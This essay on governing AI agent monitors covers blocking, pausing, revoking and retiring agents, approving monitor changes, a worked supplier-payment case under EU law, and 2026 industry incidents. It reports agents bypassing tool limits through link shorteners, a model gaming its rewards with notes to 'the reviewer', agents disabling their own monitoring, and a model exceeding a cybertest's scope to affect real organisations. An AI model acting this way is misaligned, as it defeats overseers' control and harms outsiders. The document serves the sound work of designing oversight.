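Blocking one action is the least damaging real intervention, so software can do it on fairly weak evidence and a person can review it afterwards. The user can often settle the matter at once by confirming that she intended the action. Later review doesn't help if the software allowed an action that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An agent should need permission before a step like that, even if the monitor gives the step a low score.

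The same report describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Blocking one action therefore doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal by other routes. If it keeps trying, the software should pause the session rather than keep counting separate refusals.

The operator can wait for someone to request a review of a single block. But the supplier doesn't know there is anything to review, so when a block could make someone's payment late, the software should send the case to a clerk without waiting for a complaint.

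Every pause needs a reviewer, because a pause stops harmless work along with the suspicious step and does more harm with each hour. Letting a pause lapse automatically after a few hours would be reckless for an agent that may be dangerous, though it would be fair for a driver locked out of her account. If reviewers had a long queue of cases, the agent would start running again before anyone had reviewed it.

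The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because the bank can leave its agent paused for a month and still pay the other suppliers by hand that afternoon. The time limit should apply to how long people wait. When it expires, the operator has to serve them some other way or explain why it can't, and the agent stays paused until someone has found the fault. This won't work where the agent does something no person could do in time, so an operator that depends on such an agent should arrange a substitute in advance.

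Restarting the agent should be a separate decision with a written condition. After the security incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were to stay paused until a person reviewed them.

### Revoking access and retiring an agent

Once the agent is paused, the operator can no longer claim that it must act immediately. It can wait a few days for someone to hear the other side before permanently removing the agent's access or closing a customer's account. EU law already broadly requires this for drivers' accounts, as Uber found. Extending the rule to companies' accounts relies on an analogy, but a strong one, because pausing the agent removes most of the harm of waiting.

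The power to revoke access should exist from the first day, even though a manager has to approve its use. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could deploy an agent capable of unforeseen, irreversible acts without a way to limit and withdraw its authority. Nannini and colleagues would enforce such limits outside the model. The bank should cancel the agent's payment credentials rather than rely on an instruction to stop paying.

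A wide revocation needs notice as well as review. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had just opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations when a US government order led it to withdraw two models in June 2026. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security firm, thought the model did not necessarily need restricting yet, though a more capable one might. Customers like these can't decide whether the order was justified, but a few days' warning would let them switch to another model. If the danger is too urgent for a warning, the operator should at least tell them what has stopped and when it will next review the decision.

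Permanent withdrawal should have the slowest procedure, because a paused agent can stay paused during the review without any loss. Two people should agree to the withdrawal, including one from outside the team, because the team may be frustrated with the agent or too attached to it. The operator should keep the files so that a later reviewer can reverse the decision.

The amount of review still depends on who is affected. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company resumed training from a version saved before the behavior appeared. Discarding the later version was about as final as withdrawing a model can be, but no customer had used it, so an appeals procedure would have been pointless.

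### Changing or switching off the monitor

A change to the monitor can matter more than any single halt, even if it looks like routine maintenance. If someone raises the cut-off in the million-session example so that the monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful sessions instead of 90, another 100 harmful sessions get through. That is more than twice as many as the second filter discards. The readers see only a shorter queue, which they will probably welcome.

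A second person should approve any change that lowers the monitor's sensitivity, narrows what it reads or turns it off. The person who asks for such a change often has a reason to want fewer flags, such as a deadline or a backlog, and is then not a good judge of the request. Banks commonly use the same rule for large transfers, requiring one employee to enter the transfer and another to release it.

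The requester may also be an AI agent. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had found agents weakening its safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). An agent should therefore not be able to approve such a change, and neither should a second AI, which may be convinced by the same bad argument. The approver should see the old and new settings, not only the agent's summary of them.

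Many changes will be accidental. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from running agents with weaker protections by mistake. A supplier of monitors may also replace the underlying model overnight without considering it a change to anyone's safeguards. The operator can catch both kinds of change by keeping a few thousand old sessions with known answers and running every new version of the monitor on them before it goes live. This checks whether the monitor still recognises old kinds of harm, but gives little indication of whether it would recognise new ones.

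Sometimes the monitor breaks and halts everything. The employee on duty then needs to be able to switch it off quickly, and at night she may have no colleague to ask. The safest arrangement is for the agents to stop, or to ask a person before each step, whenever the monitor is off, so that she can switch it off without letting anything run unwatched. A sole trader who uses an agent may never have a colleague to ask. Her software provider could delay any weaker setting for 24 hours and send her a reminder before it takes effect, which is a poor substitute for a second person but better than no check.

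### What happens to the supplier's invoice

Suppose the supplier's invoice is for €2,000 and due on Friday. The bank's agent tries to pay it on Wednesday morning, along with 39 others. The log records the invoice and the supplier's new account number. The monitor flags the payment because the bank has never sent money to that account.

The software blocks the supplier's payment and lets the agent pay the other 39. Fraud would do much more harm than a short delay, so blocking first is the right choice even though the flag is probably wrong. Because the due date is near, the case goes straight to the clerk. She reads the invoice, writes down her own opinion before she looks at the monitor's score, and phones the supplier on the number the bank has had for years. The supplier confirms that she has changed banks.

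The clerk clears the case, writes down why, and removes the warning from the supplier's file so that it won't count against her next invoice. The money arrives on Thursday, a day before it is due. The bank owes the supplier nothing more under Article 22, because a person made the decision that mattered and a day's delay to a payment that still arrived on time is too slight. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data, and she knows from the phone call that the check exists.

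If the clerk instead doesn't reach the case until the following Wednesday, the payment is five days late. By law, the bank then owes the €2,000 and, unless it wasn't responsible for the delay, about €3 in interest at 10 per cent and the fixed €40 for late payment. This applies whether the supplier is a sole trader or a company.

If the sole trader missed her rent as a result, she has a further claim. She can argue that software alone kept her money from her for a week and that the effect on her was serious. The bank would then owe her an explanation, a review by a person and a chance to contest the hold, and it would have to show that one of the exceptions in Article 22 allowed the decision. If it can't, Article 82 of the GDPR entitles her to compensation for the damage the breach caused, which could include her landlord's late fee. A company has no such claim and would have to recover any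 further loss under its contract or the general law.

A decent bank would not make either of them sue. It saves a great deal by stopping payments on weak evidence, and it could refund the landlord's fee out of those savings. This is an inference from the fact that the bank benefits from the monitor, and no rule obliges the bank to pay before she asks.

Now suppose the monitor stopped the whole agent because it had skipped an approval step. All 40 suppliers wait for payment, though none of them has done anything unusual. The clerk pays the urgent invoices by hand while an engineer reads the log. If the agent turns out to have skipped the step many times, a manager cancels its payment credentials, and two people may later decide to retire it. The supplier has no say in either decision and doesn't need one, because her complaint is about the money, not which software pays her. The bank should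 still keep the log for as long as she can sue over the late payment, even if it has retired the agent.

At the end of the month, a manager notices that 92 of every 100 flagged suppliers were honest and proposes to exempt suppliers the bank has dealt with for five years. The exemption would have spared this supplier a phone call. But fraudsters like to impersonate established suppliers, whose invoices attract less attention. A second person should test the new rule on old cases before approving it, and might well suggest exempting only suppliers whose account number hasn't changed.

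If the invoice was forged and the monitor let it through, the bank has usually paid the wrong person and still owes the supplier €2,000. The bank should tell the supplier as soon as it finds out, since someone is using her name and may be sending invoices to her other customers.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Microsoft has addressed the problem by drafting rules for the monitored models. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* was open to public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that the 37-page code should guide the development of the company's own models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

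A model that reliably accepted shutdown would make pausing and revoking far easier. It would also make it more important to check who is giving the order, since a model willing to shut down may also obey a stranger, as the agent that deleted its files did. The model should accept shutdown orders from authorised people, and the operator has to verify their authority outside the model.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic took a broader step in October by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was defensible even though Anthropic judged that the cases behind the decision had minimal real-world impact, because stopping a test does not burden outsiders, who had borne the risk of letting it run. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

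In an earlier incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the model internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

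These incidents also count against relying too much on later review. Before July 2026 Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That would have been adequate in a sealed environment, but with an open internet connection the damage was done before anyone could draw the sample. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep such evaluations offline by default and to run a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise, ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person. When a test needs the internet, the company wants to establish beforehand whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that breaks the limits.

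Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside assessors internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR and three other organisations as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

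Assessors like these are well placed to review the monitor as a whole. They can draw their own samples, plant harmful sessions and ask who approved the last change to the cut-off. They could also check the cases the company's staff cleared, which hardly anyone else has a reason to reopen. But a customer whose agent stopped this morning needs someone to look at her case today, and the companies have to employ that person themselves.
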